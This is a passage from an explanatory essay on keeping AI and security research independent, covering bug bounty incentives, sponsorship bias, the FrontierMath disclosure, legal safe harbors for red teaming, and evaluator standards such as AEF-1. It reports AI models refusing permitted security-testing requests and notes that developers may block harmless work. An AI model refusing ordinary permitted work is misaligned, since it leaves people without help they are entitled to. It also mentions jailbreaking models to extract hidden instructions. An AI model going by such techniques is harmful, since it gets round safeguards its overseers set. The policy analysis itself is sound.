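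Hunters complained most about vendors that replied slowly or not at all, then about disappointing decisions, such as a lower severity rating than expected. Restrictions on publishing, including NDAs, came 14th out of 16 complaints. When choosing a programme, hunters also cared little about whether it allowed publication, which came 12th out of 15 considerations.

The same hunters rated the chance to read other hunters' published reports as the third most useful feature of a bounty platform. Of the 24 interviewees, 18 said they learned from such reports, and ten used them to judge how well a company treated researchers. Hunters seem to want other people's reports to be public but seem unwilling to give up a good private programme to make that happen, so vendors face little pressure from them to allow disclosure.

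The survey may also understate how much hunters dislike secrecy. Akgul and colleagues contacted 586 hunters who had a public report on HackerOne or Bugcrowd from the first half of 2020, and believed most responses came from this group. All of them had found at least one programme that let them publish. Anyone who had refused to work under confidentiality terms or quit over them was much less likely to take part.

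Hunters were willing to criticise companies in private. Sixteen of the interviewees recalled disagreeing with a company's evaluation of a bug, and five suspected that companies might trick hunters to avoid paying them. Four thought that when platforms mediated disputes, they sided with the companies that paid them. Two said they might not report a possible flaw if it could lead to an argument about scope. But the interviewers did not measure how often hunters repeated such complaints in public under their own names, so the interviews do not show whether bounty income keeps them quiet.

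### Rankings, invitations and loyalty bonuses

Bounty platforms rank researchers because vendors receive too many bad reports. The managers interviewed for *The platformization of cybersecurity* called these reports "noise", and one described them as their worst problem. A researcher's record helps a vendor decide whose reports to read first.

Bugcrowd gives bug hunters access to different tiers of work based on their past reports. McGregor and colleagues write that this reputation system motivated some participants in the 2024 red-teaming event at DEF CON. They also explain that Bugcrowd filters submissions to its commercial clients by the submitter's past success. They wanted a similar filter for AI flaws because some participants had made claims that their own data did not support, and they wrote that they would have blocked those people in a commercial setting.

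A filter like this saves time, but it makes a hunter's standing depend on decisions by the companies whose products they attack, because a report counts only if the vendor or its screeners accept the flaw. A well-researched article about a vendor's negligence does not count, even if it helps the public more than a dozen accepted reports, and the hunter may break the rules and lose their account by publishing it.

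Hunters told Akgul and colleagues that they cared little about the ranking for its own sake, and rated reputation systems second from last among 13 platform features. They cared more about what a good reputation could bring, such as invitations to private programmes, which they rated fourth. One hunter described trying to "stay up high enough" in the rankings to keep receiving these invitations.

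Managers use these invitations as rewards. *The platformization of cybersecurity* draws on interviews with 13 managers at ten companies, one of whom said his team moved productive hunters from its public programme to its private one "as a sign of appreciation". Private programmes typically pay better, though they usually come with an NDA. Managers also took hunters to dinner, sent them branded hoodies and paid bonuses for well-written reports on flaws somebody else had already found. One wanted hunters to be loyal to the company rather than the platform.

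The managers wanted good hunters to come back, and competed with other companies for them. None described these gifts as a way to prevent criticism. But when hunters planned to publish, some managers tried to influence what they wrote. One company's standard response was to ask whether it could see the blog post and "have a say in the blog". A hunter who has just had dinner with the manager may find it harder to refuse. Many hunters clearly weren't intimidated, though, since the same manager often received reports that began by announcing publication in 90 days.

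In November 2026, OpenAI made its rewards for returning hunters more explicit by introducing a five-tier loyalty scheme with larger bonuses at higher tiers. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that an exceptional critical flaw can earn a base bounty of up to $100,000. Bonuses for loyalty, high-quality reports and testing newly launched features can raise the total to $172,000.

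The scheme clearly benefits security. Hunters who know a product well are more likely to find its deeper flaws, and OpenAI more than quadrupled its typical rewards for medium, high and critical flaws. It also applied the new rates to reports still awaiting a decision and topped up bounties from the previous 30 days, which was generous because the hunters had no way to demand it.

A loyalty scheme makes falling out with the company more expensive. Under a flat rate, a hunter who leaves OpenAI's programme can earn the same for similar work elsewhere. A hunter in the top tier would lose a bonus built up over months or years, because a rival company has no reason to honour it. OpenAI also requires hunters to get its approval before publishing, so a hunter who wants to publish against its wishes has to weigh a growing bonus against a single article. OpenAI could reduce this pressure by promising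 that criticism of the company, unlike the release of dangerous details, will never affect a hunter's tier.

### What might it cost to publish?

This could affect someone who has never received a threat. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hunter earns $40,000 a year on one platform and finds a flaw worth a $4,000 bounty, but the vendor refuses to let her publish. If she publishes anyway, she will lose the bounty, and she thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that she will also lose a year's income from the platform. Her expected loss is $4,000 plus 15 per cent of $40,000, or $10,000.

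If a salaried academic with no income from the platform found the same flaw, publishing it would cost him only the $4,000. That is less than half of what it would cost her, even if they think equally badly of the vendor.

The table adds two more invented researchers, with the same bounty and the same 15 per cent risk.

| Researcher (all figures invented) | Yearly income at risk | Expected cost of publishing |
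|---|---|---|
| Academic with no vendor income | $0 | $4,000 |
| Occasional bounty hunter | $5,000 | $4,750 |
| Regular bounty hunter | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| Academic with a grant from the vendor | $100,000 | $19,000 |

The occasional hunter is nearly as free to criticize as the first academic. If the incomes Akgul and colleagues recorded are typical, most hunters are more like her than like the regular hunter. But the regular hunters probably find the most serious flaws, so the hunters with the most to report would be under the most pressure to stay quiet. The academic with a grant has more to lose than anyone else in the table, and Geer suspected roughly this about the nine who declined to sign his report.

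The 15 per cent risk is only the researcher's estimate. If she hears a rumour that the platform banned somebody for publishing and doubles her estimate to 30 per cent, her expected cost rises to $16,000, even though the platform has done nothing. A vendor that does not intend to punish critics could lower her estimate by saying so in its terms.

The calculation leaves out what a researcher might gain. If an impressive article brings the regular hunter $12,000 of consulting work, publishing makes financial sense for her, and many researchers would publish for free because users are in danger. The calculation also treats a small chance of a large loss as equal to a guaranteed loss of the average amount. Someone who needs bounties to pay rent would probably fear the ban more than the guaranteed loss. Four of the hunters interviewed by Akgul and colleagues kept a full-time job outside bounty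 hunting for financial stability, and having that job may also leave them freer to criticise.

### What drug trials show about sponsorship

No published study appears to have measured whether sponsorship or bounty income changes how often hackers criticise vendors in public. The surveys and interviews explain why it might, but they do not compare what paid and unpaid researchers publish.

Medicine has much better evidence on sponsorship. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) reviewed it in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* for Cochrane, an international network that assembles medical evidence. They drew on 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies by who had paid for them. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as the others to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 out of 100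 independently funded studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 67 out of 100 sponsored ones would.

The sponsored studies did no worse on the usual quality checks, and they were slightly better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who was receiving which treatment. But their conclusions agreed less often with their results. The bias seems to come from choices those checks miss, such as which rival drug to test against, which results to publish and how to describe them.

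The medical figures probably don't carry over to hacking. A drug company wants a trial to succeed, and researchers who keep finding that its products fail may not get more work. A bounty hunter, however, gets paid only for finding flaws. Bounties should therefore increase the number of flaws researchers find, and any bias is more likely to affect which flaws reach the public. There is also some doubt about whether funding causes favorable results in medicine, because companies may choose to fund trials of the drugs most likely to work.

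A sponsor can limit a bounty's scope to avoid the test it is most likely to fail, much as the sponsor of a drug trial can by choosing a weak rival drug. Unpublished results are harder to study in hacking than in medicine. Many drug trials appear in a public register before they begin, so outsiders can notice when the results never arrive, but nobody keeps a register of private bounty reports.

OpenAI's loyalty scheme could help measure the effect. Researchers could count how often its bounty hunters publicly criticised the company before and after November 2026, and compare them with hunters who worked mainly for other vendors. If criticism fell only among OpenAI's hunters, that would suggest the scheme discouraged it, though a large pay rise might also have left them with less to complain about.

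### FrontierMath and its late disclosure

An AI developer that pays for an evaluation of its own models hopes for a good score, so the arrangement looks more like a drug trial than a bug bounty. In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. It first disclosed that OpenAI had funded the work on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced its o3 model and said the model had solved about a quarter of the problems, far more than any earlier model.

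Epoch said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the o3 launch. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train its models on them. Epoch held back a separate set of problems to check the results. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement, but for several weeks readers had no reason to ask whether it had.

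Epoch later published a result that embarrassed OpenAI, which had paid for the benchmark. When OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, Epoch ran its own test and reported a score of about 10 per cent, lower than OpenAI's figure. Epoch suggested some innocent explanations for the gap, including that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different selection of problems. Even so, a sponsor with control over the results would hardly have wanted the lower score published.

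The secrecy more clearly harmed the mathematicians who wrote the problems. Epoch had not consistently told them that OpenAI was paying, and it later admitted that it should have pushed harder for the right to tell them. Some might have refused to help an AI developer or asked for different terms, but they learned who the sponsor was only after they had handed over their work.

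## Does a safe harbor protect critical research on AI systems?

A researcher who is willing to lose bounties and invitations by criticising a vendor may still fear a lawsuit or a criminal charge. A legal safe harbor is meant to remove that fear. But companies and governments designed most existing safe harbors for people who look for security holes, and a lot of research on AI models covers other problems, such as whether a chatbot gives some customers worse loan advice than others.

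### How testing a chatbot could break the law

The main risks come from US law, because most leading AI developers are American. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which DJI's lawyers mentioned in their letter to Kevin Finisterre, forbids people from accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding the access they have. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and companies can sue. Anyone with a ChatGPT account has permission to use OpenAI's servers, though not for every purpose. Whether a forbidden prompt could turn permitted access into a crime depends on what "authorisation" means, and courts disagreed about that for years.

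Section 1201 of the DMCA, the copyright law behind the 2001 threat against Felten, forbids bypassing technology that controls access to a copyrighted work. Because copyright can protect the software in an AI system, a vendor might argue that a jailbreak bypasses an access control. Some wilful violations of Section 1201 for private financial gain are crimes.

A researcher can also break a contract by testing an AI system. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited jailbreaks and similar tests. The company can respond by closing the researcher's account or suing. The possibility of a suit may be enough to stop research. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2023 news report in which more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying the social network X because they feared its owner, Elon Musk, might sue.

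The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and OpenAI tried to get the case dismissed partly by alleging that the newspaper's research into ChatGPT amounted to hacking. A newspaper with a lawsuit in progress is not a typical researcher, but its testing was much like red teaming.

### Voatz asks for a veto

The online voting company Voatz, which HackerOne dropped as a customer in 2020, thought researchers should have the vendor's authorisation. Some West Virginians living abroad had used its phone app to vote in 2018. In February 2020 Michael Specter, James Koppel and Daniel Weitzner of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published an analysis of the app, which they had reverse-engineered without the company's help. They reported that an attacker could alter, block or expose a person's vote. Voatz rejected the findings, complaining that the team had studied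 an old version and had never connected it to the company's real servers. A month later Trail of Bits, a security firm that had examined the system for Voatz, confirmed the flaws.

That autumn the Supreme Court was considering *Van Buren v. United States*. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a number plate in a database he was allowed to use only for police work. A group of security researchers and companies, including Bugcrowd, had warned the Court that if using permitted access for a forbidden purpose broke the CFAA, anyone who used a website in a way its terms prohibited might be a criminal too.

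Voatz filed a brief supporting the government. It argued that the law did not need to be narrower for the sake of research, because vendors could authorise the testing they needed through bounties and hired specialists. It also argued that unauthorised researchers could do harm by publicising unconfirmed flaws.

Dozens of researchers and security companies replied in an open letter that Voatz had misrepresented how security research works, since much of it is done without the vendor's permission and still benefits the public. Attackers don't ask for permission, so a law requiring it would mainly deter people who report what they find. Voatz's own history supported their argument, since under such a law the MIT team would have needed permission from a company that went on to reject findings its own contractor confirmed.

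Voatz's worry about elections was reasonable, because officials who notice a stranger probing a live voting system can't easily tell whether it is a student or a foreign intelligence service. The MIT team had avoided this problem by not testing the live servers, but Voatz then cited that to dispute the team's results. Someone studying a hosted AI model can't avoid using the live servers.

The Court ruled for Van Buren in June 2021. According to The Federal Docket's *DOJ releases updated charging policy* (2022), it held that the ban on unauthorised access does not apply to people who are allowed to access data but do so for an improper purpose. A researcher who logs in to their own account and asks a chatbot forbidden questions is therefore probably not violating the CFAA. The Court did not decide whether a contract can put part of a computer off limits or whether that takes a technical barrier,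 such as a password.

The ruling is less reassuring for researchers whose accounts the company has closed. In 2016, a federal appeals court held that a company called Power Ventures violated the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it in writing to stop. A researcher who opens a new account after a ban might face a similar argument.

### The Justice Department's promise

On 19 May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. To qualify, a researcher must access the computer solely to test for, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability", try to avoid harming anyone, and use the results primarily to promote security or safety.

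Research on bias fits this definition badly. Suppose someone sends a recruitment chatbot hundreds of identical CVs under different names and finds that it favors some ethnic groups. Nobody has broken into anything, and the chatbot has no security hole to repair. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy lists subjects that may fall outside the existing protections for the same reason, including inaccuracy, toxic language, copyright infringement and sexual images of real people.

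Another part of the policy may help that researcher more. Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022) explains that the department will also decline most cases based only on someone exceeding what a contract allowed. If the CV test broke only the chatbot's terms of service, a federal prosecution would be unlikely even if bias did not count as a security flaw.

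The Justice Department's charging policy doesn't stop a vendor from suing researchers. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* notes that the policy has no effect on civil cases, so researchers can't treat it as a firm assurance against liability. The policy is also only an instruction to prosecutors, and the department can change it without Congress.

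### The 2024 proposal

In March 2024 Longpre and colleagues tried to fill these gaps by asking AI companies to make two promises. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, published a short version of the proposal alongside an open letter to the companies.

A company offering the legal safe harbor would promise not to sue or threaten anyone whose good-faith research followed its disclosure policy. It would treat the research as authorised under the CFAA, bring no claim against it under the DMCA, and waive any terms of service that prohibited the work. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was done in good faith.

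Longpre and colleagues thought the most important condition was that the company not be the only judge of good faith. Meta and Anthropic already had safe harbors for security research, but both reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher qualified. A company with that power can withdraw its protection after reading the findings, when its motive is strongest. Under their proposal, researchers could justify their conduct in court.

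Under the technical safe harbor, the company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, and would not limit research because the results might be against its interests. It would also offer an appeals process and reinstate researchers it had wrongly suspended.

Researchers would have duties in return. They would have to:

- test only the systems the company had declared in scope
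- report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for longer if publication would be illegal
- avoid disrupting the service or harming its users
- stop testing if they came across other people's data, report it at once and delete their copies.

Requiring researchers to stay in scope gives the vendor back some control over what they attack, since it could leave its most embarrassing product off the list of systems in scope. But for any system on the list, the proposal covers all output that the usage policy forbids, including hate speech and misinformation. That is far broader than the existing safe harbors, which mostly dealt with problems such as unauthorised access to accounts.

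Someone also has to decide who counts as a researcher. Longpre and colleagues wanted companies to delegate this decision to universities, nonprofits or government bodies. Each organisation would receive its own access keys, authorise its own researchers and take responsibility for any misuse, which the company could trace through the keys. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. The arrangement could fail if a company accepted only a few friendly partners. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggested that the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US government programme that shares computing resources with researchers, should help choose the partners. For companies unwilling to delegate, they proposed published criteria, a deadline for answering applications, and appeals, ideally reviewed by an outside body.

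After reading an early draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues thought it was still unclear exactly what those phrases covered. Cohere allowed people to stress-test its models but made no explicit legal promise.

### Could criminals claim to be researchers?

Longpre and colleagues argue that the protection would depend on what people did, so an extortionist or a terrorist could not get it just by claiming to do research. Someone who sold an attack or never reported it would break the disclosure policy and lose the protection. Malicious use would remain illegal, and companies would still have to prevent it.

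This is a good answer for lawsuits. A court examines conduct after the fact anyway, so the company gives up very little by promising not to sue people who behaved well. Few criminals are likely to be held back mainly by the fear of a civil suit from an AI company.

Timing is a bigger problem for account suspensions. A user might ask a model a long series of questions about growing a dangerous virus. If the company waits to see whether the user reports a flaw before suspending the account, and no report arrives, the user already has the answers. A blanket promise never to suspend anyone who might be a researcher would therefore be reckless.

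The proposal guards against impostors in two ways. If a university has approved the researcher beforehand, an impostor has to fool the university and then use a traceable key. If nobody has approved the researcher, the company can suspend the account first and restore it after an appeal. This delays honest researchers, which could be serious if the appeal takes two months and the paper is due in one month.

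The objection is also much weaker for some subjects than for others. Evidence that a chatbot gives different loan advice to different ethnic groups would barely help an attacker, so a company could protect that research with hardly any vetting. Yet bias is one of the subjects existing safe harbors were least likely to cover.

No company can make all testing legal. In some places, generating certain images is a crime whatever the purpose, and a vendor's promise not to sue wouldn't bind a prosecutor. Longpre and colleagues therefore asked governments to issue guidance and, where appropriate, create their own safe harbors.

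### The Copyright Office refuses an exemption

Every three years the US Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions from section 1201, and it had previously exempted good-faith security research. For the 2024 round, Jonathan Weiss asked it to exempt research into bias in generative AI. HackerOne and the Hacking Policy Council, a group that lobbies for legal protection of security research, wanted the exemption to cover research into other harmful outputs too. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of such research.

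The petition's opponents included an app makers' association and the organisations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, which worried that an exemption for AI systems might extend to disc players with AI inside. No AI developer opposed the petition under its own name.

The U.S. Copyright Office refused the exemption in October 2024. In *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, agreed that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright, but she found that section 1201 was not blocking it. She considered three barriers that researchers said they had to get past.

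| Barrier | What researchers do | Why this probably isn't circumvention |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Open a new one after a ban | A valid login does not bypass the login system, even if the terms forbid the new account |
| Rate limits, which cap how quickly a user can send requests | Space out their requests | This is closer to obeying the limit than to bypassing it |
| Safety training and filters | Word a prompt so that the model answers | The system handles the prompt like any other, and the safeguards do not control access to the work in the way the law requires |

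The Register concluded that the obstacles to the research were terms of service and the companies' control of their own platforms. In support, she quoted Longpre and colleagues, who had written that a legal safe harbor would not prevent account suspensions. Several of them had petitioned for the exemption, so she was using their paper against their petition, but she had read it correctly.

She also wanted evidence that section 1201 had stopped somebody. Researchers studying jailbreaks had left Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, out of their main experiments, partly because repeated attempts led to suspension. That showed the platform's power, but the researchers had not mentioned fearing copyright law. Reid Southen had completed his Midjourney project by opening two more accounts, and there was no evidence that the company had threatened him under section 1201.

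The Hacking Policy Council (2024) cited the many signatures on the open letter as a sign that researchers were being deterred. The Register found such general statements insufficient without an example of a project that someone had dropped because of section 1201. This standard is hard to meet, because people seldom publish accounts of research they decided not to do. But she already doubted that a vendor could win a case under that section. Widespread fear of a weak legal claim is a reason to explain the law more clearly, and she did so.

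The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that advises on these exemptions, partly disagreed with the Register. It thought that using a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden instructions could count as circumvention, and it gave more weight to researchers' statements that they felt deterred. It supported an exemption, but agreed with the Register that opening new accounts and getting around rate limits did not violate section 1201.

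The refusal still gave the petitioners something useful. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy called the reasoning "actually good news" because a researcher threatened under section 1201 could now cite the Office's view that common techniques don't violate it. The Center's analysis was co-written by the Hacking Policy Council's representative in the proceedings. The Register also worried that an exemption might wrongly suggest that anything outside it was illegal. However, a court could disagree with the Office, and the Office's reasoning doesn't cover the CFAA or breach of contract. Breaking encryption to study a model for bias might still violate section 1201.

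Suzy Wilson, the Copyright Office's general counsel, said the decision to deny the exemption was not a judgement on the underlying policy, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The Register suggested that Congress might wish to act. She also had doubts about ever authorising people to circumvent controls on servers they had no right to use, partly because the companies would have to pay to run the AI models.

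The U.S. Copyright Office has begun its next round of considering exemptions. Its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) gives supporters of new exemptions until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence and opponents until 22 February 2027 to reply. The current exemptions run until October 2027. If the Office keeps to its 2024 reasoning, an exemption for AI research would change little for people who only type prompts into a hosted model.

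### HackerOne writes a standard promise

Without a new law, researchers depend on the protection companies offer. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard text, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which its customers can adopt for their own AI systems. HackerOne had offered a similar text for ordinary security research since 2022.

A company that adopts the new safe harbor agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and not to take legal action over it. It also grants limited exemptions from its terms of service and supports researchers if a third party sues them over authorised work. These commitments closely resemble the legal half of the 2024 proposal. A standard text also saves researchers from studying a different set of promises for every company.

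The announced commitments don't include keeping a researcher's account open or giving access to anyone who lacks it. An exemption from the terms of service might prevent some suspensions, because the company would have less reason to treat the test as a violation. But a company could honour every commitment and still leave a researcher locked out after an automated filter suspended their account by mistake.

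The protection also covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If a company adopted the framework for its code editor, which ran on Anthropic's Claude, a researcher testing the editor would have that company's promise but not necessarily Anthropic's. The company would have agreed to support the researcher if Anthropic objected, which is useful but much weaker than Anthropic's own permission.

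HackerOne named no adopters when it launched the framework. It listed Anthropic among the organisations that use its services, but customers don't necessarily adopt the framework. OpenAI takes vulnerability reports through Bugcrowd, so a framework offered to HackerOne's customers may not reach it. The announcement was also partly an advertisement for HackerOne's AI red teaming service, which works better when researchers aren't afraid of the clients.

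### Ten state bills and no safe harbor

Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers, examined ten bills on advanced AI from seven American states in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). It found no safe harbor in any of them, including the four that had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut.

The bills give large AI developers duties such as publishing safety plans, assessing catastrophic risks and reporting incidents. They don't create any offences for researchers. Disclose.io was mainly concerned with research that uses a model, such as when a tester uses a chatbot to look for weaknesses in a client's network with the client's permission. A developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has one more reason to refuse that tester's requests. Disclose.io calls this an inference and notes that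 AI companies were refusing such requests before any of the bills existed.

Most of the bills are about disasters. Several apply only to events that cause more than 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and no authorised security test causes that much harm. Disclose.io argues that developers will still restrict any ability that might contribute to such an event, and so may block harmless work. That seems plausible, but the effect of the laws would be hard to separate from the companies' existing caution.

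Connecticut's law has the most helpful wording. It defines a cyberattack as access that is unauthorised or exceeds authorisation, so a test that the system's owner has approved is not an attack. But the law doesn't prohibit the AI company from treating the test as misuse. The definition also wouldn't protect the MIT team that examined Voatz, because nobody had authorised them.

These bills also do little for someone who wants to test the AI model itself. Michigan's bill does not count evaluating a model as deploying it, which, according to Disclose.io, protects a developer that tests its own product. The provisions Disclose.io describes give no comparable protection to an outsider who finds that the product fails.

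### Europe asks for access as well

The European Union has gone further with its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

The code's chapter on safety applies to the most capable models. Signatories agree to give an adequate number of independent outside evaluators free access to these models and to publish the criteria for choosing the evaluators. They also agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. The evaluators must respect users' data, avoid endangering the public and follow the company's disclosure procedure. That procedure normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days, though a company can ask for longer in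 exceptional cases, such as when publication would make a serious risk worse.

This combines the legal and technical safe harbors and adds a publication deadline shorter than the 90 days that Project Zero gives vendors. But the companies still select the evaluators. The chapter is also about "systemic" risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or escapes human control, so a study of biased loan advice would probably not qualify. A promise made to selected evaluators also doesn't protect a student testing a chatbot from an ordinary account.

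OpenAI, for instance, has signed the code, but its biology bounty requires participants to sign an NDA that covers their findings. This may not be a contradiction, because OpenAI could regard bounty hunters as separate from the code's evaluators. If so, a bounty hunter and an evaluator could find the same flaw in the same model, and only the evaluator would have a right to publish it.

### What a promise or a law can do

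A company that writes its own safe harbor can also change it. OpenAI widened its protection after reading a draft of an academic paper, and it could narrow it again just as easily. A researcher who relied on the old wording might have a defence in court for work already done, but would have no assurance about the next experiment. This is a particular problem for studies that follow a model for several years, since the promise may change before they end. Companies that sign the EU code can still leave it, but retreating is more awkward for them because they would have to show regulators some other way of complying with the law.

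A federal law barring lawsuits over good-faith AI research would bind every vendor, including those that would never offer such protection voluntarily. A company could not cancel the protection after an embarrassing paper, and a court would decide what counted as good faith. Congress could also protect research on bias and other harmful outputs, which the Justice Department's definition of good-faith research may not cover.

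A safe harbor that protects researchers from lawsuits doesn't guarantee them access to a model. A company could still close a researcher's account or reject an application for a less restricted model. Congress could forbid retaliation, but the researcher would then have to prove why the company acted, and the company could usually cite a safety filter or a staff shortage. A law could require companies to provide access, but someone would still have to decide who receives it and who pays for the computing.

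A statute would therefore most help people who already have the product. The MIT researchers had a copy of Voatz's app, and anyone who has downloaded an open AI model can keep testing it after the developer objects. A vendor could stop their work mainly through legal action. If a model runs only on the vendor's servers, the statute would make it safer for researchers to publish what they had already found, but the vendor could still block further tests.

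## Which rules keep an event independent, and what do they cost?

Even if a law barred vendors from suing researchers, organisers would still have to bargain with vendors over money, equipment and access to hosted models. An organiser can avoid this by taking nothing from vendors, but most events that test products can't do without their help. The independence of those events depends on what both sides agree before the event starts.

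### A conference without sponsors

The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, runs its annual Chaos Communication Congress without commercial sponsors, relying on ticket sales and volunteers. Motherboard reported that a four-day Congress in Hamburg had more than a thousand volunteers, who filmed the talks, gave first aid, ran the cloakroom and made sure that television crews didn't film people without permission. "Nobody gets a cent for anything," said Linus Neumann, a spokesman for the club, and volunteers often buy a ticket as well. Paying a thousand people €15 an hour for 20 hours each would cost the club €300,000, so the volunteers may well be worth more to the Congress than a few large sponsors.

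The organisers therefore have no sponsor to lose when a speaker embarrasses a company. They could still face a lawsuit like the one over Michael Lynn's Cisco talk.

Without vendors, the organisers also lack things vendors could bring, such as unreleased products, engineers who can confirm a finding on the spot, and permission to attack live servers. A speaker who finished the research at home needs none of these. But someone who wanted a crowd to attack a hosted AI model at the Congress would have to rely on ordinary accounts, which the vendor could close within hours. The arrangement works well for talks and for products that people can buy or download, but it is hard to copy because a new event can't expect a thousand people to work unpaid.

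### Hospital equipment at DEF CON

The Biohacking Village, the part of DEF CON devoted to medicine and biotechnology, asks manufacturers for the access that the Congress gives up. In its Device Lab, researchers test medical instruments, apps and other devices that manufacturers have agreed to provide. The village says that anyone who finds a potential problem reports it directly to the manufacturer. In its *Call for Devices*, it also expects researchers to follow each manufacturer's coordinated disclosure policy.

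Sven Cattell studied the lab when he was planning the first AI red-teaming event at DEF CON. In his recap for AI Village, he describes the lab as much less structured than a contest with set challenges. Researchers get access to the technology and look for any flaws they can find. They tell the manufacturer first, and once it has fixed a flaw, the researcher can blog about it and take credit for the repair. Cattell contrasts this with Bugcrowd's and HackerOne's live hacking events, where the reward is a bounty.

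Publication is therefore the researcher's reward, and a manufacturer that blocked it would be withholding that reward. The weak point is timing, because researchers wait for a fix before they publish. Each manufacturer's own policy applies, so they may wait much longer for one device than for another. Patience is reasonable when a device keeps someone alive, since a hospital can't switch it off while the manufacturer writes a patch. But a manufacturer that never finished the patch could keep researchers waiting indefinitely, and the lab would be safer with a final publication date that applied to everyone.

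Manufacturers did not always want to come, and Cattell credits Beau Woods, who built the lab, with working out how to persuade an "initially reticent industry" that the hackers meant well. The volunteer group I Am The Cavalry helped organise an early medical device village at DEF CON, which aimed for a "high-trust, high-collaboration environment" where device makers, doctors and researchers would work together on patient safety.

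By 2019 at least some large manufacturers were advertising their involvement. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, led a campaign called #WeHeartHackers to bring manufacturers to DEF CON. Abbott's *Device Cybersecurity* describes how the company joined the campaign and helped build a mock hospital in the village, where researchers defended the equipment from attack. FDA officials also attended and gave presentations alongside researchers and manufacturers, according to DiMe, a digital medicine society. Medtech Insight's *FDA Cybersecurity Forum* (2019) reports that at an FDA meeting earlier that year, companies experienced in coordinated disclosure advised others to win over their senior executives first. AI companies' lawyers and communications staff had to be won over in much the same way before the 2023 DEF CON event.

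Abbott is describing its own good behaviour, so its account is better evidence that cooperation had become respectable than that it had become easy. The FDA's part in the change also makes the lab harder to imitate, because a manufacturer that needs the regulator's goodwill has a reason to attend when the regulator does. The White House briefly gave AI companies a similar reason in 2023, but an organiser can't count on that every year.

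### Minimum conditions for evaluators

AI evaluators have tried to set out what they need from vendors in a shared standard, AEF-1, so that each of them doesn't have to negotiate from scratch. The standard comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organisations that test AI systems, and its first version dates from December 2025. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists eight founding members of the forum, including METR, RAND (a research organisation) and Transluce (a nonprofit laboratory that builds tools for studying AI models). It also notes that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard. Transluce's page *AI Evaluator Forum* lists Sean McGregor, lead author of the paper on the 2024 contest at DEF CON, among the speakers announced for the launch.

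AEF-1 covers commissioned evaluations, not hacking events, but most of its conditions would suit either.

Evaluators who own shares in the company under test, or whose immediate family do, should take no part in the evaluation. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, call this strong guidance but want further safeguards. They would also forbid evaluators to sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate, much as US law restricts what financial auditors can sell to their clients. Even an evaluator with no shares may hope that the company will hire it again next year, which is harder to spot than share ownership.

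Some evaluators avoid that temptation by refusing the vendor's money. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Evaluation reports*. FAR.AI, another research nonprofit, says in *We are committed to transparency* that it relies on philanthropy to stay independent. Philanthropists can lose interest, though, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls their support too unpredictable and too small for the testing needed.

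The conditions on access, summarised in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), are more demanding. Evaluators must at least be able to send the model any questions they like, and ideally they can also examine its internal workings. They need enough computing power to explore and repeat their tests, and enough time to be thorough. By this measure, the 2023 DEF CON event let participants do only a small part of an evaluation.

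AEF-1 uses the term "analytic autonomy" for editorial control, meaning that the evaluator decides what to examine, which methods to use and how to present the results. A few months before the standard came out, OpenAI had the right to approve METR's report on GPT-5, which is hard to reconcile with this condition. METR's staff contributed to AEF-1, according to METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025), so they knew from experience why the condition was necessary. Evaluators also have to be open about their methods, so that readers can judge whether they used their freedom well.

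Under requirement 5.4, on disclosure, evaluators must publish and follow a policy for handling the vulnerabilities they discover. Each evaluator writes its own policy, but a vendor can read it before agreeing to an evaluation, and the public can later check whether the evaluator followed it.

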